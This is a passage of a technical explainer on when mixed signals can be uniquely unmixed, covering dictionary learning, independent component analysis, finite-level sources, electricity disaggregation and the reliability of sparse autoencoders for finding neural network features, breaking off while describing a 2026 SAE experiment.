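For larger k, the proof matches subspaces before it matches columns. Suppose k = 2 and components 1 and 2 act together in many readings. Different readings may use different pairs of B's columns, but B has a limited number of pairs, so with enough readings, one pair must account for two independent readings. That pair therefore spans the same plane as columns 1 and 2 of A. The same holds for every other pair in A. The plane of columns 1 and 2 crosses the plane of columns 1 and 3 along column 1, and Hillar and Sommer show that the matching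 planes of B cross along one of B's columns. For k = 3, the same argument first reduces three-dimensional subspaces to planes, and so on for higher k.

This argument uses k·C(n,k) readings for each combination of components, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k components from n. The total is k·C(n,k)², or 4,050 readings for ten components with two active. If the activities are drawn at random, k + 1 readings per combination are enough, because k + 1 random readings almost never share a k-dimensional subspace unless they come from the same combination. The total then falls to (k + 1)·C(n,k), which is 3 × 45 = 135 readings in the same example.

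An observer usually can't choose which combinations occur. If they occur at random, Hillar and Sommer divide the required number of observations by the acceptable probability of failure, so allowing a 1% chance of failure raises the number from 135 to 13,500. This is very cautious, because if all 45 pairs are equally likely, about 600 observations give a 99% chance of at least three readings for every pair.

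The number of combinations is a much bigger obstacle. For 4,096 components with 40 active at once, (k + 1)·C(n,k) is about 10⁹⁸ readings, more than any data set could supply. The theorem shows only that this many readings are enough, and Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments suggest fewer are needed when the number of channels isn't too small.

They also describe an experiment in which researchers used a random matrix to compress small patches of natural images to half as many numbers, then ran dictionary learning on the compressed data. The learned columns looked like noise, but correlating the inferred activities with the original patches recovered the striped patterns that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed images. Appearance is therefore a poor test of a learned dictionary, because a correct column can look meaningless.

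### Noise and missing combinations

Real readings contain noise, and real components don't act in every combination. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) deals with both problems. If B reproduces every reading to within a small enough error ε, every column of A lies within a constant times ε of a rescaled column of B. The constant depends on the matrix and the data, and it can be large if the subspaces meet at small angles.

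They also relax the requirement that every combination occurs. It is enough to have a set of combinations where each component appears equally often and no other component appears in all the combinations that include a given component. For example, if ten components sit in a circle and each acts with one neighbour at a time, there are ten pairs instead of 45. Component 1 acts with 2 and with 10, and only component 1 belongs to both pairs. The earlier example, with pairs 1 and 2, and 3 and 4, fails this test because component 2 is present whenever component 1 is.

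Although there are fewer combinations here, they require more readings in total. Each of the ten pairs needs 46, making 460, compared with 135 for Hillar and Sommer's random draw. The general formula for the total is n(k − 1)·C(n,k) + n, which still grows with the number of possible combinations. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations of small systems, however, success became very likely at a small fraction of this number.

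Their theorem also covers some matrices that fail the spark condition. One example has five channels and six components, where each of the first five components enters only its own channel and the sixth enters channels 1, 3 and 5 equally. Components 1 and 3 together can produce the same reading as components 5 and 6. But if the components are arranged in a circle and only adjacent pairs act together, components 1 and 3 never act together, and the observer can still learn the matrix.

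The observer may not know how many components there are. If the observer models the ten components in a circle with 12 columns, the theorem still guarantees that eight of the true columns are among them, given at least 67 readings of each pair. With fewer than ten columns, no matrix can reproduce the readings within the permitted error. A sufficiently good fit therefore sets a lower limit on the number of components.

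### Fewer readings

Cohen and Gillis obtain much smaller numbers for systems with at least as many channels as components, provided the columns of A are independent. They look at the n subspaces that are each spanned by all but one of the columns, instead of all the subspaces spanned by k columns. A reading with at most k active components lies in at least n − k of these n subspaces.

Suppose another matrix fits the data, but none of its n subspaces matches a particular subspace of A. If any n − 1 of the readings on that subspace of A are independent, each subspace of the other matrix can contain at most n − 2 of them. Each reading must also lie on at least n − k of the other matrix's subspaces, so there can be at most n(n − 2)/(n − k) such readings. If there are more, one of the other matrix's subspaces must match the subspace of A.

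With ten components and five active, 17 well-spread readings on each of the ten subspaces are enough, or at most 170 in total, compared with 1,512 from Hillar and Sommer's random count. The total grows roughly as n³/(n − k)², so it grows only in proportion to n if a fixed share of components is always inactive. The requirement is much higher when almost all components are active. With nine of ten active, Cohen and Gillis can construct 800 readings that fit two different matrices.

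They leave the underdetermined case open. It has C(n, m − 1) relevant subspaces instead of n, but an observer may not need to find all of them. For example, with four components and three channels, four well-chosen planes out of the six are enough.

Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, take on the underdetermined case without counting combinations. Minimising the sum of absolute activities doesn't work by itself when A is unknown, because simply lengthening the columns lowers the sum. Sun and Huang therefore add a penalty based on the "volume" of the matrix, det(AAᵀ), which grows as the columns get longer or spread further apart. In the two-channel example it equals 3, because each of the three pairs of columns spans a parallelogram of area 1 and the volume is the sum of the squared areas. They minimise

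½ log det(AAᵀ) + √m · √(r₁² + … + rₙ²)

over all matrices and activities that reproduce the readings exactly. Here rᵢ is the sum of the absolute activities of component i over all observations. Shorter or more tightly bunched columns reduce the volume, but larger activities are then needed to reach the same readings.

The true matrix is the only best answer, apart from order and scale, if the activities satisfy a *scattering condition*. To check it, we rescale each component's activities so that rᵢ = 1. We then multiply each observation's list of activities by any number between −1 and 1 and add the results. The points we can reach this way form a region inside an n-dimensional cube with sides from −1 to 1. This region must contain a particular rounded body, and their surfaces may touch only at certain points.

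For three components and three channels, this body is a ball that touches each face of the cube at one point. For three components and two channels, it is larger and touches each face along a circle, so fewer channels require more varied activity. If two components always act in the same proportion, the region is flat and can't contain the body. The condition guarantees only that the observer can recover the matrix. To recover the activities as well, the observer still needs a matrix for which ℓ1 minimisation finds every k-sparse activity.

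Sun and Huang claim that random sparse activities satisfy the scattering condition with high probability once the number of observations is of the order of (n²/m) log(n²/m). Their more detailed bound also depends on k. Their formal definition of the sparsity level counts silent components, but the theorem and its proof count active ones. With k as the number of active components, the probability of failure is at most

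4 · exp[(n/2) log(n²/m) − N·k²·m/n³].

The headline rate therefore applies only if k is a fixed share of n. When a smaller share of components is active, each observation provides less information and N must be larger. The last step of the printed proof also appears to use an inequality in the wrong direction, so the rate should be treated as unproven until someone confirms it.

For comparison, the underdetermined results require these numbers of readings. The last row gives the number at which Sun and Huang's bound on the failure probability drops below 1.

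| Guarantee | n = 10, k = 2, m = 5 | n = 4,096, k = 40, m = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Specially constructed activities, any suitable matrix | 4,050 | about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Random activities, every combination present | 135 | about 10⁹⁸ |
| Noise and missing combinations allowed | 460 | about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| ℓ1 and volume, random activities | about 820 | about 1.8 × 10⁹ |

For the larger system, the headline rate gives about 340,000 observations, ignoring constant factors, far below the 1.8 billion from the detailed bound. Even so, if the claim is right, the requirement falls from a number of observations that would be impossible to collect to one that a large computing project could manage.

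### Unique but hard to find

None of these uniqueness results guarantees that an algorithm will find the answer. Sun and Huang describe their minimisation as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with its size. Garfinkle and Hillar call the search for the sparsest dictionary intractable in general, and note that even checking the spark condition is NP-hard.

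Exhaustive search is possible in principle. Cohen and Gillis describe an algorithm that tries groups of readings until it finds a group that lies on a single subspace of the required kind. In the example with 170 readings, it may have to check about 10²³ groups of 17.

Most practical algorithms alternate instead. They hold the matrix fixed and estimate the activities, then hold the activities fixed and improve the matrix, and repeat until the fit stops improving. This is fast, but it can stop at a wrong answer. Suppose one component acts at a time in two channels, the true columns point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and each produces equally many readings of the same size. The algorithm starts with columns at −10, 0 and 67.5 degrees:

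1. Each reading goes to the column nearest in direction. The column at 0 degrees gets all the readings of component 1, the column at 67.5 degrees gets those of the other two components, and the column at −10 degrees gets none.
2. Each column moves to the best fit for its readings. The column at 0 degrees already fits perfectly, and 67.5 degrees is the best compromise between 45 and 90, so neither moves. The column at −10 degrees has no readings to fit, so it doesn't move either.

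The algorithm stops here, with one wasted column and two components merged into one. The observer can detect the mistake in this case because the readings at 45 and 90 degrees miss their assigned column by 38% of their length. If the noise were that large, the observer might accept the answer. Engineers often restart such algorithms from several random positions and keep the best fit, which makes a correct answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

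Many cases are much easier than the worst case. Sun and Huang tested an alternating algorithm on a system with 20 components, ten channels and five active components, using 200 observations. Over multiple runs, the total squared error in the matrix stayed at about 10⁻⁸. Their bound only guarantees recovery with at least 1,225 observations, so either the bound is loose or this system was unusually easy. We can't tell which from a single system size. For random activities and at least as many channels as components, Cohen and Gillis cite an efficient algorithm that needs roughly n log n observations when about √n components are active.

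An observer can also test a solution after finding it. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that if the learned matrix and activities satisfy the assumptions of their theorem, the solution is unique up to the noise, whichever algorithm produced it. Checking the assumptions is feasible for small systems, but no efficient method is known in general.

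## What can replace sparsity?

Dictionary learning relies on sparse activity. When most components are active most of the time, an observer needs a different assumption, for example that the components are independent or that each has only a few possible levels.

### Independence and the Gaussian exception

Components are *independent* if knowing the activity of some gives no information about the others. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) looks for a mixing matrix that would explain the readings as mixtures of independent components.

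Kofidis shows that, even with as many channels as components, the covariance of the channels (how much each channel varies and how strongly each pair varies together) determines the mixing matrix only up to a rotation. Suppose two independent components, each with variance 1, reach two channels. The columns of the mixing matrix could be (1,0) and (0,1), or the same pair turned by 45 degrees, (0.71,0.71) and (−0.71,0.71). Both matrices give the same covariance, because each channel has variance 1 and the channels are uncorrelated.

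If the activities of both components follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the observer can't tell which matrix is correct. The mean and covariance describe a Gaussian distribution completely, so both matrices predict the same readings. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, stresses that this exception is genuine and not a weakness of the proofs.

Now suppose each component is −1 or 1 with equal probability. With the upright columns, the readings fall on the corners of a square, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). With the turned columns, they fall on the corners of the same square rotated by 45 degrees, such as (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41). A few readings are enough to tell the two sets of columns apart.

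The *fourth cumulant* captures this kind of difference in a number. For a component with mean zero, it is the average of s⁴ minus three times the square of the average of s². It is 0 for a Gaussian and −2 for the coin flip. The fourth cumulant of a sum of independent signals is the sum of their fourth cumulants, and multiplying a signal by w multiplies its fourth cumulant by w⁴. If the observer adds up the channels with weights u, the result therefore has the fourth cumulant

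κ₁(u·a₁)⁴ + … + κₙ(u·aₙ)⁴.

Here aⱼ is column j of A, κⱼ is the fourth cumulant of component j, and u·aⱼ is the weight of that component in the sum. The fourth cumulant of the first channel is −2 with the upright columns and −1 with the turned columns, although the variance is 1 in both cases.

An observer can estimate the fourth cumulants from the readings and search for columns that reproduce them. With four channels, there are 35 distinct fourth cumulants, and each component adds four unknowns, three for its direction and one for its size. With two channels, there are five distinct fourth cumulants, but three components have six unknowns, so the observer also needs cumulants of higher order to determine the columns.

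The full distribution of the readings contains all of this information. When no component is Gaussian, this distribution determines the mixing matrix if and only if no two columns are parallel, a result that Wang and Seigal take from Eriksson and Koivunen. The result does not limit the number of components, so two channels could in principle reveal the columns of a hundred of them. Components with parallel columns, as several copies of one AI model might have, reach the channels in the same proportions, so the observer can always merge them into one component. Forré also notes that a component only has to be non-Gaussian, so its fourth cumulant may be zero, although a method that uses only fourth cumulants would miss such a component.

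### One Gaussian component

Two Gaussian components always make the mixing ambiguous, because the observer can blend them as in the 45-degree example. With a single Gaussian component, whether the mixing is ambiguous depends on the matrix.

The test of a matrix uses an m-by-m table for each column, containing the products of every pair of weights in that column. The table of (1,1) consists of four ones, and that of (1,0) has a one in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A column's table is what its component adds to the covariance when the component's variance is 1. Wang and Seigal prove that, if no two columns are parallel, the mixing is identifiable exactly when no combination of the columns' tables, with positive or negative coefficients, equals the table of a direction that isn't parallel to any column.

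The matrix with columns (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) fails this test. The table of (1,2) has rows (1,2) and (2,4), and we get it by adding:

- −1 times the table of (1,0);
- 2 times the table of (0,1);
- 2 times the table of (1,1).

The earlier pair of accounts, with third column (1,1) or (1,2), could produce identical readings because their non-Gaussian parts are the same and their Gaussian parts contribute equally to the covariance. If the two Gaussian disturbances each have variance 1, the Gaussian parts of components 2 and 3 each have variance 2 in the first account, while those of components 1 and 3 each have variance 1 in the second. In both accounts, the Gaussian parts add a table with rows (2,2) and (2,4) to the covariance.

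The third column could equally be (1,3) instead of (1,2), because in two channels the tables of any three non-parallel columns can add up to every symmetric table.

The ambiguity also depends on what the other components contain. Moving from the first account to the second requires removing Gaussian variation from component 2, which is impossible if that component is a coin flip. Forré calls such a component *Gaussian-free*, because no independent Gaussian part can be split off from it. With this matrix, every alternative third column requires removing some Gaussian variation from component 1 or component 2, so the mixing is unique if both are Gaussian-free.

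With more channels, the condition often holds. Wang and Seigal work out when it does for a *generic* matrix, which in practice means one whose weights come at random from a continuous distribution. The limit is m(m − 1)/2 components, except that two channels allow two components and three channels allow four:

| Channels | Most components for a generic matrix |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 |
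| 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 15, sometimes 16 |

Counting solutions explains the exceptions. When n is one more than m(m − 1)/2, the equations for a direction whose table fits have 2^(m−1) solutions, including non-real ones, and the n true columns are among them. With three channels and four components, there are four solutions, all of them true columns. With four channels and seven components, there are eight solutions, one more than the number of true columns. Non-real solutions come in pairs, so the extra solution must be real, and it gives a false column. With six channels and 16 components, there are 16 extra solutions, and whether any of them is real depends on the matrix.

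Matrices with a special structure can be exceptions to the rule. One example with four channels has the columns (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0) and (1,1,0,0). Three components are well within the limit of six, but the last two channels are always zero, so the problem reduces to the two-channel example. Wang and Seigal know of no fast algorithm for checking a particular matrix.

They also tried their estimation method on 50,000 small photographs, cut into patches of 7 by 7 pixels. Each patch gave 49 channels, and they looked for 114 components, one of them Gaussian. Estimates from two separate halves of the data had visibly similar columns, and the two Gaussian columns had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means parallel. The method therefore gives repeatable results on these images, but the components could still be wrong, because the independence assumption could fail in the same way in both halves.

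### How many observations independence needs

These theorems assume that the observer knows the exact distribution of the readings. With a limited recording, components that are almost Gaussian are hard to separate. Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg studied this in *Quantifying Identifiability in Independent Component Analysis* (2014) by contaminating Gaussian components with a small share of another distribution. Their results suggest that if that share shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N as the number of observations N grows, the observer can recover only AAᵀ, which covariance alone provides. For 10,000 observations, 1/√N is 1%.

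Strongly non-Gaussian components can be difficult too. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) considers ten components in two channels, with columns spaced evenly at 18 degrees. The observer knows the number of components, their distribution and the spacing, and has to estimate only how far the whole arrangement is rotated. To get within 4.5 degrees at least three times out of four, whatever the rotation, the observer needs at least about 60.3 million observations.

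The difficulty comes from symmetry. The fourth cumulant is 0.6 in every direction, so it shows that the readings aren't Gaussian but contains no information about the rotation. The distribution varies with direction only through an extremely weak ripple that repeats 20 times around the circle. The required number of observations grows exponentially with the number of components.

Xiao and colleagues also describe an estimator that meets the target, and their bound guarantees that it succeeds with about 15 billion observations. The paper is a preprint, and ChatGPT helped develop and check its proofs. Even spacing is unusually symmetrical, so other matrices may need far fewer observations.

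### Known mixing, unknown activities

Attribution still faces the more serious limit from the running example, where the reading (2,3) has multiple solutions, (2 − t, 3 − t, t), even if A is known exactly.

Independence does make some values of t more plausible than others. Suppose the activities are independent and the probability density of each is proportional to e^(−|s|), so large activities are rare. The probability density of t, given the reading, is then proportional to

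e^−(|2 − t| + |3 − t| + |t|).

The most likely value is t = 2, which basis pursuit also gives. But there is a 24% probability that component 3's activity was below 1 or above 3. Recording more moments doesn't narrow this range if they are independent of this one.

The observer therefore gets only a range of probable activities for each occasion. Calculating that range requires knowing how each component's activity is distributed, which the readings may not determine. In Eriksson and Koivunen's four-component example, the same disturbances could belong to either pair of components, so the readings did not determine even the typical size of each component's activity.

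### Components with only a few levels

Suppose three components are each either off or on, and a single channel adds them with weights 1, 2 and 4. The eight possible combinations give the totals 0 to 7, each once. A total of 5, for example, means components 1 and 3 are on. One channel is therefore enough to identify the states of all three components, even if all three are usually on.

With weights 1, 2 and 3, the total does not always identify which components are on, because a total of 3 could come from component 3 alone or from components 1 and 2 together. Switching components 1 and 2 on and component 3 off is therefore in the null space, the set of changes that leave the total the same. Weights 1, 2 and 4 avoid this problem because every change in their null space takes some component to a level other than off or on. One such change is adding two units of component 1 and removing one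 of component 2.

Behr and Munk treat the general case, in which the weights are unknown too, in *Identifiability for Blind Source Separation of Multiple Finite Alphabet Linear Mixtures*. The observer knows the *alphabet*, the list of levels a component can take. For one channel with positive weights, they prove that the weights and all activities are identifiable under these conditions:

- The weights add up to a known total.
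- Different combinations of levels always give different readings.
- Each component appears alone at some point, at its second-lowest level while all others are at their lowest.

For components that are off or on, the last condition means that each weight appears on its own somewhere in the recording. The observer can then find the weights from the smallest upwards. Suppose the readings include 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6:

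1. The smallest reading above 0 is 1, so one weight is 1. This explains 0 and 1.
2. The smallest unexplained reading is 2, so another weight is 2. Together, the two weights explain 0, 1, 2 and 3.
3. The smallest unexplained reading is 4, so there is a weight of 4. The three weights explain everything up to 7, and no readings are left over.

The procedure determines the number of components, so the observer doesn't have to know it in advance. The observer does need to know the total of the weights. The readings 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 also fit weights of 1, 2 and 3, with 4 as 1 + 3 and 6 as the sum of all three. Knowing that the weights add up to 7 rules those weights out. If the weights can be negative and their total is unknown, Behr and Munk require 2n + 2 particular combinations to occur instead of n.

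For components that switch at random, the chance that the mixture is still ambiguous falls exponentially with the number of observations. In a simulation with three components, each equally likely to be at either of two levels, the solution became unique after 4.39 observations on average, while seeing each component alone took 14.79. These numbers grow quickly with the number of components. With 20 components that are each on half the time, the chance that only a particular one is on at a given moment is about one in a million, and seeing every component alone takes about 3.8 million observations on average. If each is on only 5% of the time, about 190 are enough. Sparsity makes the necessary observations much more common, though it isn't required here.

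A second channel can also separate combinations that give the same value in the first. If three components have weights of 1, 2 and 3 in the first channel and a weight of 1 each in the second, component 3 alone gives (3,1), while components 1 and 2 together give (3,2).

### One meter, many appliances

*Energy disaggregation*, also called non-intrusive load monitoring, applies this idea to household electricity. It tries to work out which appliances are on from one meter that records the total power. Suppose a lamp uses 50 watts, a fridge 100 and a television 150. A reading of 150 watts could then mean that the television is on alone or that the fridge and lamp are on together.

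George Hart's 1992 method, the classic approach, avoids many such ties by looking at changes in the total:

1. Find the moments when the power jumps and then settles at a new level.
2. Measure each jump in real power and in reactive power, which flows back and forth between the supply and devices such as motors without doing useful work.
3. Group jumps of similar size.
4. Match each group of upward jumps with a group of downward jumps of the same size, and treat the pair as one appliance switching on and off.
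5. Add up the energy used between each matched pair of jumps.

If the total goes from 0 to 100 and then to 150 watts, the jumps are 100 and 50, so the fridge and the lamp are on. Reactive power is a second channel. The fridge's motor may cause a jump in reactive power that the television doesn't, even when their jumps in real power are equal.

Hart's method still relies on a form of sparsity. Many appliances can be on at once, but the method assumes that they rarely switch at the same moment. If the fridge and lamp start together, their combined jump in real power looks like the television's. The method also has trouble with two identical lamps, appliances whose power varies continuously, and devices that never switch off.

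Any method that uses only the current total can only distinguish combinations that give different readings. Fifteen appliances that are each off or on have 32,768 combinations. If they use 10,000 watts when all are on, at least two combinations must differ by less than a third of a watt. Noise makes the problem worse. If two equally likely combinations are 10 watts apart and the meter's error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 watts, even the best method picks the wrong one 31% of the time. Averaging 16 readings with independent errors reduces this to about 2%, provided no appliance switches in the meantime.

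A program that works in the homes it learned from may not work in a new one. It can learn from homes where researchers also metered each appliance, but the next home may have a more powerful kettle, or a heater that uses as much power as the first home's kettle. The weights and the list of components can both change. A fair test therefore leaves entire homes out of the training data, not just some days from each home. *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (2026) covers this harder case. Public recordings for such research include REDD, which Kolter and Johnson released in 2011, and a two-year study of households in the United Kingdom.

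The choice of score also matters. A kettle that runs for 15 minutes a day is off 99% of the time, so a program that always reports "off" is 99% accurate without detecting anything. A useful evaluation must report how many periods of use the program detected and how much energy it assigned to the wrong appliance.

### Several environments

Independence is often an unrealistic assumption. Guests at a party answer each other, cold weather makes several heaters run at once, and features in a neural network may tend to occur together. A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) shows that, with as many channels as components, the mixing is identifiable for sufficiently general components that are only *pairwise mean independent*. One component's activity then doesn't change another's average, though it may change how widely the other varies.

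Observing the same system under different conditions can also replace sparsity. In the 45-degree example, covariance couldn't distinguish the upright columns from the turned ones. Suppose component 1 has a variance of 4 instead of 1 in a second recording. The upright columns then give the channels variances of 4 and 1, while the turned columns give both channels a variance of 2.5. Covariance can therefore distinguish the matrices, even if the components are Gaussian.

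Different delays can serve the same purpose as different recordings. If each component has its own rhythm, the covariance between current readings and those from a moment ago provides a second table. *Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage* (Ogawa and Matsumoto, 2026) treats non-Gaussianity and varied observations as two ways of removing the same rotational ambiguity. In its numerical experiments, covariances at several delays made the mixing identifiable for Gaussian components.

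These examples still assume that the components are uncorrelated. Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, drop that assumption as well. They use data from several *domains*, such as brain scans of different people. The mixing matrix and the dependence between components are the same in every domain, but the strength of each component differs. The model for one domain is

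x = ADs,

where D multiplies each component's activity by a factor specific to that domain. If G is the covariance of the components, the covariance of the channels is ADGDAᵀ. A single domain isn't enough, because the observer can choose almost any A and adjust G to fit. Each further domain has to fit the same A and G, and only its scaling factors are new.

Xu and colleagues prove that the mixing matrix is identifiable if the scaling factors vary enough across C(n + 3, 4) domains, where n is the number of components. That is 15 domains for three components and 8,855 for 20. They describe this as a worst-case requirement and report that far fewer often suffice. With three components and three channels, one or two domains give fewer covariance entries than unknowns, so at least three are needed.

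Their result requires at least as many channels as components, and no column of A may be a linear combination of the others. The observer can then invert the estimated mixing to recover the activities on each occasion. A component's sign may still flip from one domain to another unless all the scaling factors within each domain have the same sign. Ogawa and Matsumoto also assume at least as many channels as components, so neither result covers an underdetermined system.

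## Do sparse autoencoders recover a neural network's hidden features?

Identifying dependent components from several domains requires at least as many channels as components, but a neural network may represent far more features than it has dimensions. Researchers have therefore gone back to sparsity and dictionary learning to find these features. Their most popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary.

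### Why a network might use superposition

Under superposition, the n feature directions in A outnumber the m activations at a layer, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. Reading one feature therefore also picks up some of the others.

Sharing a channel does little harm if features are rarely active together. Suppose two features share one channel, with weights of 1 and −1, and activities can't be negative. If only one feature is active, a reading of 0.7 means feature 1 is active at 0.7, and a reading of −0.4 means feature 2 is active at 0.4. A decoder can therefore use the positive part of the reading for feature 1 and the positive part of its negative for feature 2 (an operation called ReLU). This fails only when both features are active. For example, activities of 0.7 and 0.4 give a reading of 0.3, which looks like feature 1 alone. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition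 in Neural Networks*, point out that the share of variance this decoder misses falls towards zero as the features become sparser. A purely linear decoder always misses at least half of each feature's variance.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, calculate how much a simple network can gain from superposition. Their network compresses n inputs into m channels and reconstructs them with a power function such as t³. Each input is independently nonzero with probability p. If each channel carries only one input, the network can reduce its squared error by an amount proportional to pm. If the network uses the cubic function, has more than m³ inputs, and p is below about 1/m³, superposition can reduce the error by an amount proportional to pm³. For ten channels, that is about 100 times as much, ignoring constants. This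 helps explain why a network would superpose rare features, though the theorem covers only a toy model with independent inputs.

### One pass through the encoder

An SAE with n learned features has an *encoder* matrix W with n rows, a dictionary B with n columns and an offset c. The common TopK version works as follows:

1. Subtract c from the activations and multiply by W, which gives each learned feature a score.
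2. Keep the k largest scores and set the rest to zero. These are the estimated activities.
3. Multiply the activities by B and add c back to rebuild the activations.

In symbols:

ŝ = TopK(W(x − c))
x̂ = Bŝ + c

Training adjusts W, B and c to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over many activations. Older SAEs use ReLU instead of TopK and add a penalty on the sum of the activities.

Basis pursuit and matching pursuit solve a new problem for every reading, whereas an SAE applies the same formula to all of them. This makes the SAE fast enough for billions of activations, but it limits which activities the SAE can recover. The earlier example had three channels and five components, with columns (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,1) and (1,2,3). If the first row of W is to give component 1's activity whenever one other component is also active, it has to be (1,0,0) to give the right answer when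 the other component is 2 or 3. But when component 1 is active at 1 and component 4 at 2, the reading is (3,2,2), and this row gives 3 instead of 1. A search over all pairs would find the right activities, because no other pair fits that reading.

In an underdetermined system, no choice of W can read every component exactly in every combination. That would require WA = I, where I is the identity matrix, which is impossible when n is greater than m. TopK removes many small errors, but it doesn't correct the scores it keeps. Shi and colleagues report a similar gap in theoretical models. The number of channels a linear map needs to recover every combination of active features grows almost as fast as the square of k, while the number needed for sparse optimisation is roughly proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

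Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore test an encoder that takes several steps. It starts from ŝ⁽⁰⁾ = 0 and repeats

ŝ⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(Qŝ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − c))

five times. AbsTopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, so activities can be negative. The matrix Q lets each step correct the previous one. If Q = I − WB, for example, the expression in brackets is the previous estimate plus W applied to the part of x that the estimate doesn't yet explain. Training learns Q from the data, so it doesn't have to take this form.

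### What the theorems promise

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem to argue that separate runs of a TopK SAE should learn the same columns. The theorem requires perfect reconstruction and the spark condition. Song and colleagues argue that training pushes the dictionary towards the spark condition because it encourages the encoder to recover s from Bs. If the encoder always did so, two k-sparse lists with the same reading would have to be identical.

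But a one-pass encoder can't make this round trip for every k-sparse list if k is at least 2 and n is greater than m, because that would again require WB = I. Trained SAEs also leave some error, and with thousands of features the theorem requires far more readings than anyone could collect. The argument is a reason to expect TopK SAEs to agree fairly well, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

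Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study what an SAE returns when it fits the data as well as possible. In their model, features are independent and non-negative, and the SAE uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. They derive that the true columns are an optimal solution if the overlapping columns point in opposite directions or to the corners of a polygon, although the activities can be wrong even then.

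In one of their examples, three columns of equal length in two channels point 120 degrees apart. Activities of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) give a reading of about (0.17, 0.3). From this the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), missing two active features. Basis pursuit with non-negative activities would return (0.4, 0.2, 0), which fits the reading exactly but is also wrong. Adding the same amount to all three activities doesn't change the reading, so the encoder causes only part of the failure and the rest comes from missing information.

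Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers the true activities in the limit of extreme sparsity, where at most one feature is active at a time. The active feature's column then gives its activity, and the other columns give scores of zero or less, which ReLU sets to zero. This condition is very strict. If 4,096 independent features are each active about 1% of the time, around 40 are active at once, and the chance that at most one is active is about 10⁻¹⁶.

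*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more positive result for a training method called *bias adaptation*, which adjusts a threshold for each learned feature so that the feature is active only occasionally. The paper models each activation vector as a sparse sum of features with non-negative activities. There can be more features than dimensions, provided that the number of features grows only polynomially with m. The paper proves that the method recovers all the true feature directions when the data come from this model and meet further conditions.

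This theorem doesn't contradict Cui and colleagues' examples, because correct columns don't guarantee correct activities. It is also a stronger kind of result than a uniqueness theorem, because it proves that a specific procedure reaches the answer. Chen and colleagues tested a more practical version of the procedure on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and report that its features were more consistent between runs than those of the methods they compared it with. The true features of those models are unknown, so the experiment can't confirm that the theorem's conclusion holds there.

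### One dictionary, two sets of active features

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs can have exactly the same dictionary and still disagree about which features are active. Theorem 3.2 constructs a dictionary for which this happens. With k = 2 and two channels, it can contain these four columns:

- (1, 0)
- (0, 1)
- (0.89, 0.45)
- (0.45, 0.89)

The reading (2,3) is 2 times column 1 plus 3 times column 2. It is also about 0.75 times column 3 plus 2.98 times column 4. Both explanations have two active features and fit equally well, but they share no features. One SAE could always use columns 1 and 2 and another columns 3 and 4, and comparing their dictionaries would still show perfect agreement.

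For larger k, the proof puts every column in the same k-dimensional space and repeats the construction in one plane of that space. If k were 40, such a dictionary could reproduce only 40 dimensions of a 768-dimensional layer, so it would be a poor model of real activations. The theorem shows that a stable dictionary isn't enough to determine the activities, but not how often trained SAEs have this problem.

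Their other main theorem gives conditions under which it can't happen. Two SAEs learn nearly the same dictionary and activities, apart from order and sign, if:

- the restricted isometry property holds for the combined supports of any two observed inputs, instead of every possible combination;
- every feature is the only one shared by some pair of observed supports, and no two features always occur together;
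- the activities within each support vary enough in every direction;
- both SAEs rebuild every input with a small enough error.

After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They found that their original condition on varied activities was too weak and replaced it. The Lean proof doesn't derive everything from the new condition, so readers still have to check the rest by hand.

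The theorem also requires a tiny error, below about 10⁻⁴⁴⁰⁰ for inputs of length 1, 4,096 features and k = 40, using the constants in the printed proof. One reason is that the proof allows inputs with the same support in one SAE to be spread over every possible support in the other. Nelson and colleagues measured squared errors of around 0.15 to 0.18 on a language model. The theorem suggests what might make SAEs agree, but its guarantee doesn't cover any of the SAEs they trained.

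### The 2026 experiment

Nelson and colleagues compared independently trained SAEs on artificial and real activations. All the activations had 768 dimensions, and each SAE had 4,096 dictionary columns and k = 40. They generated the artificial activations without noise from 4,096 known directions. In the "i.i.d." data these directions were independent and uniformly random, and in the "mixture" data they formed clusters, so some overlapped more. The real activations came from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2.

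They trained four kinds of SAE:

- **TopK**, the standard version.
- **AbsTopK**, which also allows negative activities.
- **Regularised**, which adds to AbsTopK a penalty that encourages the restricted isometry property for features likely to be active together.
- **Multistep**, which adds the five-step encoder to the regularised version.

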